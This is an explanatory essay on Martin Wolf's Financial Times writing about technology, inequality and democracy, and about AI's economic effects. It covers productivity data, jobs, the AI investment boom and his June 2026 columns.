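# Martin Wolf's Financial Times columns on the economics and politics of AI

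## Martin Wolf's views on technology and democracy before 2023

Martin Wolf is chief economics commentator at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. Since 2023 he has written repeatedly about how artificial intelligence may affect economies and democracies, and in September 2026 he publicly supported slowing its development. Through the 2010s, by contrast, he thought that enthusiasts overrated digital technology as a source of growth. He worried more about who would get the income from it, and about what would happen to democratic politics if that income went to a small number of owners.

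Wolf has been a financial journalist for more than 35 years. He sat on the Vickers Commission, which reported on British banking in 2011, and in 2019 he won the lifetime achievement prize of the Gerald Loeb Awards for business journalism. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, once called him "the world's pre-eminent financial journalist", as Prospect recalled in *When markets fail according to Martin Wolf*. The Irish Times republishes his columns under licence, Valor prints them in Portuguese for Brazilian readers, and FT Chinese translates them.

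Readers often complain of Wolf's pessimism. In the preface to *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), the book that sets out his political thinking most fully, he answers that he owes his existence to two pessimists: his father, a Jewish playwright who left Austria in 1937, and his mother's father, who got his family out of the Netherlands on a trawler as the Germans invaded. Wolf adds that his biggest mistakes came from optimism, most recently about finance and voters. He was more optimistic in *Why Globalization Works* (2004), where he called liberal democracy the only system capable of sustained prosperity and political stability. The New York Review of Books later described that view as the elite consensus of the time.

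Most of what Wolf says about technology relies on productivity statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment or because firms have found better ways of doing things. Economists isolate the second cause by calculating total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that more labour or capital does not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, the stock of capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, with a third of national income going to capital and the rest to labour. Weighted by those shares, extra capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and extra labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are total factor productivity growth, while labour productivity has grown by 2%. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes many parts of an economy, so it should eventually affect these figures. It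 may do so through automation, which replaces workers in a task, or through augmentation, which makes them more productive at it.

### Robots and their owners

In February 2014 Wolf devoted two consecutive columns to *The Second Machine Age*, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argued that industrial machines had multiplied muscle power, that computers would now do the same for intelligence, and that most of the change was still to come because computing power grows exponentially. In a column carried by The Irish Times, Wolf first questioned whether the data showed such a change, since growth in US output per hour had surged in the 1990s and early 2000s and then subsided. But he took seriously Brynjolfsson and McAfee's explanation that statisticians miss much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. He found it "quite plausible"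 that the digital economy had done far more for welfare, and even for GDP, than the official figures showed.

Wolf was more worried about distribution. The top 1% of Americans earned 22% of all income in 2012, more than double their share in the 1980s. Among the causes he listed were global markets in which the winner takes nearly everything, and rents from intellectual property. Economists define a rent as income beyond what is needed to bring something into production. His example was the gap between what Google's search algorithm cost to develop and what it is worth. His last reason for alarm was that great inequality of wealth becomes great inequality of power, and equal citizenship becomes a pretence. The book he published nine years later largely elaborates on that point.

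Wolf turned to remedies on 11 February, in *Enslave the robots and free the poor*. He opened with a story about Walter Reuther, the American car workers' leader, visiting an automated Ford plant in the 1950s. When his host asked how he would collect union dues from the robots, Reuther replied by asking how the host would get the robots to buy Fords.

Wolf then reviewed several gloomy forecasts. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, two American economists, had argued that robots might leave future generations poorer in total. They reasoned that income would pass from young workers to the robots' owners, mostly retired people who save less, leaving less money to educate the young and build machines. Wolf called this ingenious but thought it likelier that the adjustment would be painful as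 firms laid people off, that pay for unskilled work would fall far below any acceptable minimum, and that income would become still more unequal. He also reported evidence against blaming technology for past increases in inequality. Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated that executive pay and the growth of finance could account for two-thirds of the rise in top incomes.

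Wolf doubted that education would solve the problem, since nobody knows which skills employers will want in thirty years and most people will never join a creative elite. He proposed redistribution through a basic income for every adult and public funding for education and training at any age. He suggested that taxes on pollution and on rents, especially those from intellectual property, could pay for it. His boldest suggestion was that the state could automatically take a share of the income from the intellectual property it protects, since societies create property rights.

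Wolf did not say how large a share of patent income the state could take before it discouraged inventors. Patents exist to reward invention, so not all of the income from them is rent in the strict sense. But he argued firmly that a society of a few huge winners and a vast number of losers, which he called techno-feudalism, would be "a choice not a destiny", because economic and political institutions decide who gains.

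### The case against the techno-optimists

By the following summer Wolf had lost patience with the optimists about productivity. *Same as It Ever Was*, subtitled "Why the Techno-optimists Are Wrong", appeared in the American journal Foreign Affairs in July 2015. The blog Afflictor excerpted the core of it under one of Wolf's own lines, *Who Really Cares About The Internet When One Considers Clean Water And Flushing Toilets?*

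Wolf took his numbers from the economist Robert Gordon, the leading sceptic about recent innovation. US labour productivity, which Wolf loosely called output per worker, grew by an average of 2.3% a year between 1891 and 1972 and 1.4% between 1972 and 1996. Growth returned to the earlier rate between 1996 and 2004, when email and online commerce arrived, then fell to 1.3% between 2004 and 2012. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at 2.3% growth, but takes about 54 years at 1.3%.

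Wolf again argued against Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who held that GDP omits much of what the internet gives people. Before June 2007 even the richest person on earth could not buy an iPhone, so its price was in effect infinite, and price indices do not reflect the fall from that level. Wolf granted all of this but answered that the statistics had missed such gains since the nineteenth century. They had left out most of what people gained from the telephone, electric light and running water, and those gains were much larger.

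This argument is good but limited. Unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown relative to the measured ones, and a list of free apps does not show that they have. Wolf did not quite refute that explanation, though, since he compared importance but gave no estimates. Szudejko (2015), who summarised *Same as It Ever Was* for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, complained that its conclusions rested on assumptions instead of systematic evidence. That seems harsh on the historical half, which Gordon's data support, but fair on the forecast, because slow growth up to 2012 is weak evidence about machines that nobody had yet built.

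In February 2014, Wolf had thought the undercounting might well be serious, but now he called recent innovations "relatively trivial". He repeated his concern about distribution, in places word for word, and *Evaluating the Future—and Managing It* (2015), a blog post, quotes those passages at length. He wrote that information technology must have caused some of the stagnation in median incomes and the rise in inequality, even though it had done little for growth. These two claims are in some tension, because if machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should have risen quickly. The claims are consistent only if technology had mostly redirected income, through rents and winner-takes-all markets, and had not yet displaced much labour.

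Wolf made one exception to his scepticism. If the world was approaching "the singularity", by which he meant artificial intelligence surpassing all human intelligence (others call this superintelligence), then everything must change. This is a very large exception, because it means his scepticism about smartphones and social networks did not extend to machines that think. Wolf recalled it in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (2025), where he added that the next few years might finally prove his scepticism wrong.

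Wolf pursued both lines of argument for the rest of the decade. In *Chega de otimismo fácil* ("Enough of easy optimism"), published in Valor in July 2016, he warned against assuming an easy return to a long-past era of dynamism. Two years later he returned to the subject of robots. The French writer André Gorz had predicted in 1984 that waged work might lose its central place by the end of the century. In an opening that Waechter (2018) quoted in *Jobs and the machine*, Wolf judged the timing of this prediction wrong, noted that serious analysts thought its direction was right, and asked whether human beings would become "as economically irrelevant as horses".

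### Why markets and democracy need each other

If technology was not going to rescue growth, politics would have to cope with weak growth, and Wolf describes how badly it was coping in *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*. He uses "democratic capitalism" to mean a market economy combined with liberal democracy. Following the political scientist Larry Diamond, he defines liberal democracy by free and fair elections, active citizens, equal civil rights and a rule of law that binds everybody. He claims that neither the market economy nor liberal democracy can survive in the long run without the other.

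Wolf argues that markets and democracy both reject inherited status. People who are free to buy, sell, change jobs and start businesses on equal terms will sooner or later ask why they have no vote. Industrialization then gave them the power to demand one by drawing workers into cities, where they could form unions, and by making elites depend on them, since states at war needed literate soldiers and employers needed educated staff. Democracy also depends on markets. Wolf (2022) argued in *Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*, an article drawn from the book, that there can be no independent citizens without private property and markets open to all.

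The claim that capitalism needs democracy looks like the weaker half of Wolf's argument, because China has combined markets with one-party rule for four decades. Wolf calls the Chinese system bureaucratic authoritarian capitalism and regards it as a significant challenger. He argues that its tendency to corruption damages both the economy and the party's legitimacy, though this damage has not brought the system down so far.

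Wolf also sees a tension between capitalism and democracy. Capital can move beyond a democratic state's borders, and markets give richer people more influence, which conflicts with the democratic principle that everyone counts equally. Rising incomes make this tension bearable because one group can gain without another losing, so the slow productivity growth described in the 2015 essay becomes a political problem. In Wolf's account, middle incomes stagnated, industrial jobs disappeared and people without degrees began to fear for their place in society. Easy credit hid these problems until the financial crisis of 2007–09. Governments then rescued the banks, and many voters concluded that the people in charge were both corrupt and incompetent. Skilled propagandists turned the resentment into cultural and racial hostility. Wolf accepts that racism and status anxiety matter in their own right,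 but he argues that they would not have disrupted societies so deeply if the economy had done better.

Rent-seeking, the pursuit of income by extracting it from others instead of producing more, feeds the same process. Wolf calls the result rentier capitalism. He sees declining competition, rising monopoly and, in Publishers Weekly's summary, executives who care more about avoiding tax and inflating share prices than about productive investment. Money then buys political influence, especially in the US, and that influence erodes the tax base and weakens the regulation that might have curbed the rents. The New Statesman's reviewer (2023) noted that this view is close to those of Bernie Sanders and John McDonnell, two left-wing politicians, and supposed that the comparison would horrify Wolf.

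Wolf proposes many kinds of reform, united by an idea of citizenship as mutual obligation. The Fabian Society's reviewer reports that he now dismisses universal basic income as a "delusion", and finds this puzzling in someone who thinks AI could conceivably make most humans economically irrelevant. Geoff Crocker, writing in Basic Income Today, points to a passage where Wolf says that work may cease to provide most people with a reliable and satisfactory income. Crocker has a stake in the matter because he campaigns for a basic income, but the puzzle is real, since Wolf himself proposed a basic income in 2014 as an answer to this future.

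A more damaging criticism is that Wolf's reforms depend on the consent of the elites he blames for the crisis. It comes from the reviewer for CEME, a British think tank on markets and ethics, who works in public choice, the study of politics as the product of self-interested behaviour. The London Review of Books described the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which better capitalism and better democracy each require the other.

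Wolf's answer in the book is partly that there is no alternative. He writes that attempts to rebuild a society from scratch have always ended in destruction and despotism, so change must build on what exists, though he concedes that it may fail. This explains why he appeals to elites without giving much reason to think they will listen. The history he recounts offers a better reason, since elites have shared power before when they needed soldiers and skilled workers. But they have that incentive only while they need those people, and machines able to do the work would weaken it, which is one way to read his 2026 warning about autocracy.

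### Technology companies and social media

Before ChatGPT, Wolf wrote about technology companies chiefly as concentrations of power. He began *Taming the masters of the tech universe* (2017) by noting that eight of them, including Apple and Samsung, were together worth $4.7tn, or 30% of the combined market value of the other 92 companies in the world's top 100. He concluded that nobody had elected the industry master of the universe and that policymakers needed to get "an intellectual grip" on what was happening. A reader asked in a letter, *Martin Wolf, we sure don't need a Basel Committee for Large Technological Companies Supervision* (2017), whether self-appointed technocrats would be any more capable.

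Wolf treated social media as a secondary cause of democracy's decline. In 2022, he wrote that new media had facilitated the rise of identity politics and resentment but had not created them, and that the long-run causes were economic. He was much more alarmed about falsehood itself. In the book, he argues that democracy depends on informed debate among citizens, which becomes impossible once people stop trusting in the notion of truth. His main example was a politician, Donald Trump, who lied that he had won the 2020 election. Wolf still wanted new rules for the platforms, and according to Crocker's review for Compass, he recommended a ban on anonymous comments and posts. He blamed social media considerably more when he later used it as a precedent for AI.

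## 2023 to 2025: productivity, jobs and doubts about control

On 10 May 2023, just over five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the FT published *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* (Wolf, 2023). In it, Wolf returned to the horses he had written about in 2018. Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1900, used for haulage, transport and the cavalry, and the number has since fallen by about three-quarters. Wolf asked whether machines more intelligent than people, and perhaps more creative, could make people obsolete too. He had heard that this threat was remote but regarded that as a matter of belief. Most of the column is about less extreme possibilities.

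### White-collar work and white-collar votes

On jobs, Wolf relied on a paper by the MIT labour economist David Autor and several co-authors, which distinguishes automation from augmentation. As Wolf summarised its findings, most people now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980 the new jobs were mainly middle-paid ones in factories and offices. Since then they have mostly been highly paid professional jobs and, to a lesser degree, low-paid services, so middle-paid work has declined. New kinds of work appear only where technology augments workers. Over the past four decades automation has eroded demand for labour more than before, and augmentation has not made up the difference. Wolf found this discouraging, especially as productivity had grown slowly over the same period.

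Wolf found more reason for hope in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. They estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. They expected it to add about 1.5 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for a decade, once firms had widely adopted generative AI. The gain would come from lower labour costs, new jobs and higher output from workers who kept their jobs.

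An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year would leave output per hour about 16% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. US labour productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg News in *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. At that rate output per hour rises by 14% in ten years, and at 2.8% it rises by 32%.

The Goldman economists also thought that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, and more than that in rich countries. Estimates for the US ranged from 15% to 35%. Office administration, law, architecture and engineering were the most exposed occupations, and construction, installation and maintenance the least. Earlier machines replaced manual labour and then routine clerical work, whereas generative AI can write and summarise, which many well-educated people are paid to do. Exposed workers would not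 necessarily lose their jobs, since a lawyer who hands a third of the work to a machine may take on more cases. But Wolf saw a danger that the middle and upper-middle classes would lose economic and social standing even if the economy as a whole became more productive.

He then explained why the horse comparison fails: "Unlike horses, people will not disappear. They have votes, too." His book, published that year, blamed much of the populist revolt on people without degrees who feared for their place in society. Articulate, well-organised graduates with the same fear would be a new source of anger. Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 forecast about 47% of American jobs, has come to a similar view. In an interview for *Is AI the cure for economic stagnation*, published by ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, he said he expected no mass unemployment but worried particularly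 that people in professional services would lose status.

### Why Wolf thought nobody could control AI

Wolf also considered AI's effects beyond the economy. He wrote that AI might bring better science and judges who take no bribes, but also perfectly faked pictures and identities, richer plutocrats, near-total surveillance and more effective manipulation of elections. He quoted the historian Yuval Harari, who fears that machines able to use language could destroy the conversation on which democracy depends. He also cited Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who wants society to understand such harms before it releases AI.

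Wolf doubted that AI could be regulated the way drugs are. A regulator can test a drug because it has a known target, the human body, and a known goal, a cure of some kind. AI is a general-purpose technology that may change economies, military power, politics, education and science all at once, and he thought predicting its effects would be like trying to foresee those of the printing press in the fifteenth century. Countries would also disagree about which effects to prevent, and any that did agree could not stop the rest. His example was China, which gave up projecting naval power in 1433. Other countries did not, and they eventually defeated it. He concluded that humanity is a species of competing Doctor Faustuses who will make almost any bargain for knowledge and power, and that "the AI revolution will roll on".

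The first half of this argument proves less than Wolf wanted. Nobody foresaw everything that electricity would do either, yet governments wrote rules for wiring, appliances and power stations as they learned where the dangers lay. A government can ban a particular use, such as fake identities, without a complete theory of the technology. His point about competition is harder to answer, though China is an odd example. It acted alone, with no agreement binding its rivals, and more than four centuries passed before British warships defeated it in the Opium War. The episode shows that holding back alone can harm a country in the very long run, but we can learn little from it about a pact among the leading powers, which is roughly what Wolf came to favour in 2026.

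### Davos and a test for genius

In January 2025 Wolf heard the case for AI in two interviews at the World Economic Forum in Davos, one with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and one with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Hassabis described AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. His rule of thumb was that finding one structure takes a student an entire PhD. AlphaFold had found 200 million, which would have taken students about a billion years, and DeepMind had made them freely available. Medicine might now make 50 to 100 years of normal progress in five or ten. Amodei spoke of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre".

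Wolf wondered whether these AIs were truly geniuses. He proposed giving an AI all the physics known up to 1906, and nothing later, to see whether it could produce Einstein's general theory of relativity. The date was well chosen because the AI could work from special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, and from the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had laid out half a century earlier. It would have to supply the physical idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which Einstein took until 1915 to complete.

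The test would be hard to run. Today's models were trained on many accounts of relativity, so someone would have to train a new one only on text from before 1907 and make sure that no later text was included.

Wolf's test also requires more than skill at solving problems. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture starts with an exact question, and a computer can check the finished proof if every step is written out. Einstein had neither advantage. He had to decide that Newton's account of gravity needed replacing, invent the concepts to replace it, and judge the result against limited evidence, such as a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. An AI could therefore prove very hard theorems and still fail the test. Almost no human would pass it either. Wolf's economic argument did not depend on it, because he thought the effects of such problem-solving should be remarkable whether or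 not it counted as genius.

### Two futures, and who chooses between them

Those effects might include faster growth in total factor productivity, which had been modest for decades. Wolf therefore admitted that events might soon prove his 2015 scepticism wrong. He also expected trouble. Demand could fall sharply for workers "whose asset is trained, but largely routine, intelligence". New treatments might raise the cost of healthcare and of much longer lives. He reused the word "techno-feudalism" from his 2014 column to describe a society in which successful AI concentrated wealth even further.

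Wolf drew his range of possible outcomes from *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023) in the IMF's magazine. It describes two possible paths for each of productivity, income inequality and the dominance of large firms. On the worse productivity path, businesses adopt AI slowly, or use it for what Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call "so-so technology", such as the automated supermarket checkout, which replaces a worker without producing much more. This idea offers another possible explanation for the tension in Wolf's 2015 essay, where technology hurt workers but hardly raised output. On the better path, AI takes over part of most people's work, frees them for harder problems and speeds up research, so the economy grows permanently faster.

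The effect on inequality depends on whom the technology helps. If managers use it to replace well-paid workers, Brynjolfsson and Unger expect people to drift into low-paid jobs where customers value a human presence, such as nanny or hospital orderly, but they do not expect mass unemployment. If it mainly helps the inexperienced, pay could become more equal. In a study of 5,000 call-centre workers, the newest and least skilled gained most from an AI assistant. The third fork, whether large companies will dominate, depends on cost. GPT-4 took more than $100 million to train, which favours large companies, but free models that anyone can adapt might let small firms catch up.

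Wolf borrowed Brynjolfsson and Unger's productivity fork but paired soaring productivity with equally large disruption. In their version, AI complements workers in the high-productivity future, and inequality is a separate question. He also left out their main message, that the worse path is the one of least resistance in every case and that policy can move society off it. Wolf had said much the same in 2014, when he called techno-feudalism a choice, but in January 2025 he sounded closer to fatalism. Hassabis wanted effective global limits on the use of AI, but Wolf thought China and the US were unlikely to work together on them. He took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap model had just surprised the markets, as confirmation that no country would monopolise the technology. He ended by recalling the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, allowed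 that the concern behind it might prove wise, and concluded that AI was already out of Pandora's box.

### The conversation with Krugman

On 20 June 2025 Wolf discussed these ideas with Paul Krugman, an economist at the City University of New York. Krugman later published the transcript as *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, with the subtitle "In which we admit to being confused".

Wolf and Krugman agreed that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines since the early nineteenth century, and that it has never lasted. Wolf recalled that industry employed about 40% of British workers in the 1950s and employs about 10% now, yet a larger share of the population has a job. Krugman gave the example of American coal mines, which by 2000 produced more than they had in the 1940s with 85% fewer workers. Some places suffered, but the country did not run out of work.

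Wolf was more willing to imagine that this time would be different. Playing devil's advocate, he asked what would happen if machines did most analytical thinking and robots improved as well. For much of the workforce, the marginal product (the extra output that one more worker adds) might then be little above subsistence, and in a competitive market wages would fall with it. Krugman thought this possible but unlikely, because it had not happened before and because robot plumbers were a long way off. The comparison with horses is a good reply to his first reason. Railways increased the demand for horses to cart goods to and from stations, so until motor vehicles arrived, a Victorian could have confidently cited that record as evidence that machines would not replace horses.

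Wolf suggested that AI's effects might be larger than most people expect but slower to arrive, as with electricity, which took about 40 years to transform production. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they replaced tall, cramped mills, built around a single steam engine, with sprawling one-storey factories. Krugman knew this history well but did not think AI was following the same course. He saw companies rushing to install it before anyone had shown that it was useful, and he compared this to the fashion for putting "blockchain" in company names. Wolf's explanation was that AI is easy to try, because a firm can ask a chatbot the questions it used to give to a law clerk or a mid-level consultant without rebuilding anything.

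Wolf and Krugman had both noticed that graduates were struggling to find jobs. Krugman called the American decline dramatic but could not tell how much of it was due to AI and how much to President Trump's tariffs. Wolf said Autor had told him that AI should be easier to absorb than the surge of Chinese imports, because the imports closed factories in particular towns, while AI's effects will spread across the whole country. Wolf still worried about the politics. When he went to university, 5% of young Britons did so, and now 40% do, largely because there are many more of the kinds of office job that AI threatens. Krugman was more hopeful. He grew up on a street where plumbers lived beside middle managers like his father, and he thought AI might bring back that kind of equality by devaluing people who "push symbols around". But that equality would come partly from graduates losing ground,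 which would hardly ease Wolf's worry.

Wolf and Krugman left open whether AI would make the technology companies still more powerful. Krugman attributed the great technology fortunes to network effects, where everyone uses a product because everyone else does, and he was unsure that AI worked the same way. But AI seemed to him to favour whoever could pay for enormous server farms, and Wolf thought that meant the existing giants.

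### The productivity figures by late 2026

American productivity growth has recovered from the slump that Wolf described in 2015. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, output per hour outside farming grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. This is close to the 2.3% average for 1891 to 1972, which Wolf had used to show how poor recent growth was. In the latest quarter, output per hour grew at an annualised 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the bureau will revise this one on 8 December. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%. When output per hour rose at a 4.9% rate in the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* warned that one quarter does not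 make a trend.

It is much less clear that AI caused the productivity growth. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) traces the steady growth back to the pandemic, before most firms had used a chatbot. The recovery has not been general either. Frey (2025), in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*, put labour productivity growth across the advanced economies at about 0.8% a year over the past decade, down from roughly 2% in the 1990s.

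*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The research team included Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis of Stanford University. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29% over those three years. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25%.

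Yotzov and colleagues set these answers beside two forecasts that are very far apart. One is the Goldman estimate that Wolf had used. The other is Acemoglu's calculation that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. His measure leaves out the effect of extra equipment, so the two are not strictly comparable, but that cannot explain most of the gap. Spread evenly over their periods, the figures look like this:

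| Source | Estimated effect of AI | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, forecast | 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.5 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US executives' expectations | 2.25% over three years | 0.75 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, all executives' expectations | 1.4% over three years | 0.5 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, all executives' experience so far | 0.29% over three years | 0.1 |
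| Acemoglu, forecast | at most 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 |

US productivity growth from 2023 to 2025 was about one percentage point a year higher than in the previous business cycle. If American executives are right about their own firms, AI explains perhaps a tenth of the difference. The timing also suggests that AI's contribution was small. A US Census Bureau survey cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that 5% of businesses used AI in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025, yet productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025.

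The survey probably misses some gains. Executives chose among broad categories, the lowest of which covered any gain below 5%, so many may have rounded a small improvement down to nothing. Yotzov and colleagues also counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, and they finished before the stronger models of 2026 appeared. The survey found wide use with little effect. Krugman's rush to adopt AI would produce that result, but the early decades of electricity looked the same, so the survey cannot settle that disagreement. Goldman's economists had already allowed for a delay. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* separately forecasts that the addition to annual US growth will reach only 0.4 points by 2034.

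Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that the wait will be worth it. He argues that a spreadsheet calculates reliably, while AI produces drafts that may be wrong in plausible ways. Someone with expertise has to check them, and he calls the time this takes a "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent checking. In customer support, where the work is standard and errors are easy to spot, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Experienced programmers working on their own software took about 19% longer with AI tools than without them. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of labour productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by just 0.2% over 2025.

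The verification tax is the most useful idea in this debate because it predicts where gains will appear first. The tax is close to zero for mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, but little legal or medical work can be checked that way. Frey's numbers are weaker than his reasoning. The programmers in his example were using the tools of early 2025, and he compares the San Francisco figure, a change over a whole year, with an annualised figure for a single quarter. He had not changed his mind by 22 November 2026, when Partridge (2026) interviewed him for MoneyWeek in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, under the headline "Don't expect AI to work miracles".

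Frey's deeper argument is close to the one Wolf took from Autor. Frey told the World Economic Forum (2026) that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, vaccines or computers. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle makes a related complaint in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), that nearly all the economic studies are about how much more AI will let us produce and few are about what people will want the extra output for. She notes that broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, well short of Goldman's 1.5, while Anthropic's scenarios for GDP growth range from 2.4% to 15.4% a year.

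Wolf had always cared as much about who receives the gains as about their size, and the official figures on that are less encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American workers received 53.0% of business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Nobody has shown that AI caused this, and it probably did not cause much of it if its effect on productivity is still as small as executives report. But any boom would begin with labour's share already at a record low.

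## June 2026: the AI boom, jobs and the concentration of power

In June 2026 Wolf wrote three consecutive weekly columns on whether AI was a bubble, a boon or a bane, and answered "up to a point, yes, and yes". The first, *A guide for the perplexed on AI*, appeared on 3 June, according to QOSHE, a site that indexes newspaper columns. Wolf took the title from Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher who tried to reconcile philosophy with revelation. Wolf admitted that he did not understand what AI would mean for humanity, but did not think this was a reason to stop trying.

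### Railways, the South Sea and Nvidia

In a column that a blog republished as *MARTIN WOLF ON THE AI BUBBLE*, Wolf distinguished two kinds of bubble. In the first, something important is happening but markets cannot estimate the returns, so investors overpay and companies overbuild. Share prices eventually collapse and many businesses go bankrupt, but the infrastructure remains and other people find uses for it, as they did for the railway tracks of the nineteenth century and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s. In the second, the excitement is about nothing, as in the Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of the early eighteenth century, which ruined some investors in France and England but changed little else.

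Wolf tentatively put AI in the first group. The models impressed him, especially when they worked as agents, and some providers, notably Anthropic, were reporting huge rises in revenue. He also compared Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, with Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the dotcom boom. Both companies' share prices soared, but Nvidia's earnings soared too, while Cisco's net income only doubled in the two years to July 2000. The ratio of share price to annual earnings per share, which investors often use to see how much future growth they are paying for, passed 200 for Cisco at its peak and for Nvidia in 2023. Nvidia's earnings then grew enough to bring the ratio down without a crash, but Cisco's never did.

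The comparison shows that Nvidia's shareholders were paying for actual earnings as well as hope, but it is weak evidence of whether AI is profitable. Nvidia's earnings come from what other companies spend on building AI. If those companies are overbuilding, Nvidia's profits are a product of the bubble and will shrink with it. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers who use the models. Wolf acknowledged that Nvidia's earnings and Anthropic's revenue might not last after the investment surge ended.

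Wolf also cited analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, suggesting that AI was already producing a huge "hidden" jump in US real GDP. In 2015, however, he had dismissed the internet's unmeasured benefits because statisticians had always missed such gains. He did not explain why unmeasured gains deserved more weight this time.

The railway comparison also has a weakness, because tracks and cables last for decades, while newer chips soon make the processors in a data centre obsolete. Investors who bought a failed AI company's assets would get useful buildings and power connections but ageing computers. In an earlier FT column, *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) reported that the industry's optimists defended the boom as a "good" industrial bubble rather than a "bad" speculative one, but he thought it was probably both.

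Wolf also did not discuss debt, which is odd given that he traced much of the populist revolt to the banking crisis of 2007–09. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* focuses on debt. A fall in share prices mostly makes shareholders poorer, whereas a credit bubble ends in defaults that spread from one lender to the next. Another article in New Left Review describes how Meta arranged the financing of a data centre so that others bear the risk that superintelligence and its profits never arrive. The dotcom crash and the 2008 crisis both followed manias, but the second did far more damage because banks had lent so much. Wolf's two categories therefore leave out the factor that most affects how bad a bust would be.

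AI shares fell steeply on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and that the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10% from its recent peak. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), Nvidia was down 9% during the day and its rival AMD 15%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

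Investors worried about financing and returns on AI spending, but also that the victorious Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at UBS, the Swiss bank, thought that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity America was due to add in 2028. Investors could fear such pauses without doubting that AI is useful, because limits on construction could hurt AI companies' shares even if demand were strong.

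Munchau (2026), in *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, called the fall "a correction, not a crash". That was a reasonable description, given that the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. Anthropic still floated on the stock market later in November, and New Left Review had reported an expected valuation of around $1tn. Investors bought the shares, which suggests they did not think AI was another South Sea bubble.

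Nvidia can lose 9% of its value within a day without any change in what it sells, which shows that investors are unsure of its future profits. Wolf defined the first kind of bubble by that uncertainty, so his judgment has held up so far. It was a fairly safe judgment, though, because "bubbly" but with something real underneath would fit a further boom, a correction or even a crash. Only the discovery that AI is worthless would refute it.

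### Benefits, harms and who may judge them

Wolf drew up his lists of AI's benefits and harms with ChatGPT, after "some to-ing and fro-ing". The ten benefits were better healthcare, faster science, far higher productivity, education at scale, progress on climate and clean energy, accessibility (through tools such as automatic translation), better public services, better transport and safer workplaces, more creativity, and wider access to knowledge. The ten harms were loss of human control and accountability, lethal new weapons, mass unemployment, vast power "in the hands of monsters", mass surveillance, misinformation, threats to cyber security, bias disguised as objectivity, the erosion of human agency and skill, and environmental harm from systems that consume so many resources.

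Wolf found both lists entirely plausible, but they don't show how likely or how large each item is. Some entries also describe the same event from two points of view. If AI lets a firm produce as much with half the staff, the firm becomes more productive and the other half may become unemployed. Wolf's main conclusion was that someone will do whatever the technology makes possible, because businesses and governments are competing. He expected races for both the boons and the banes.

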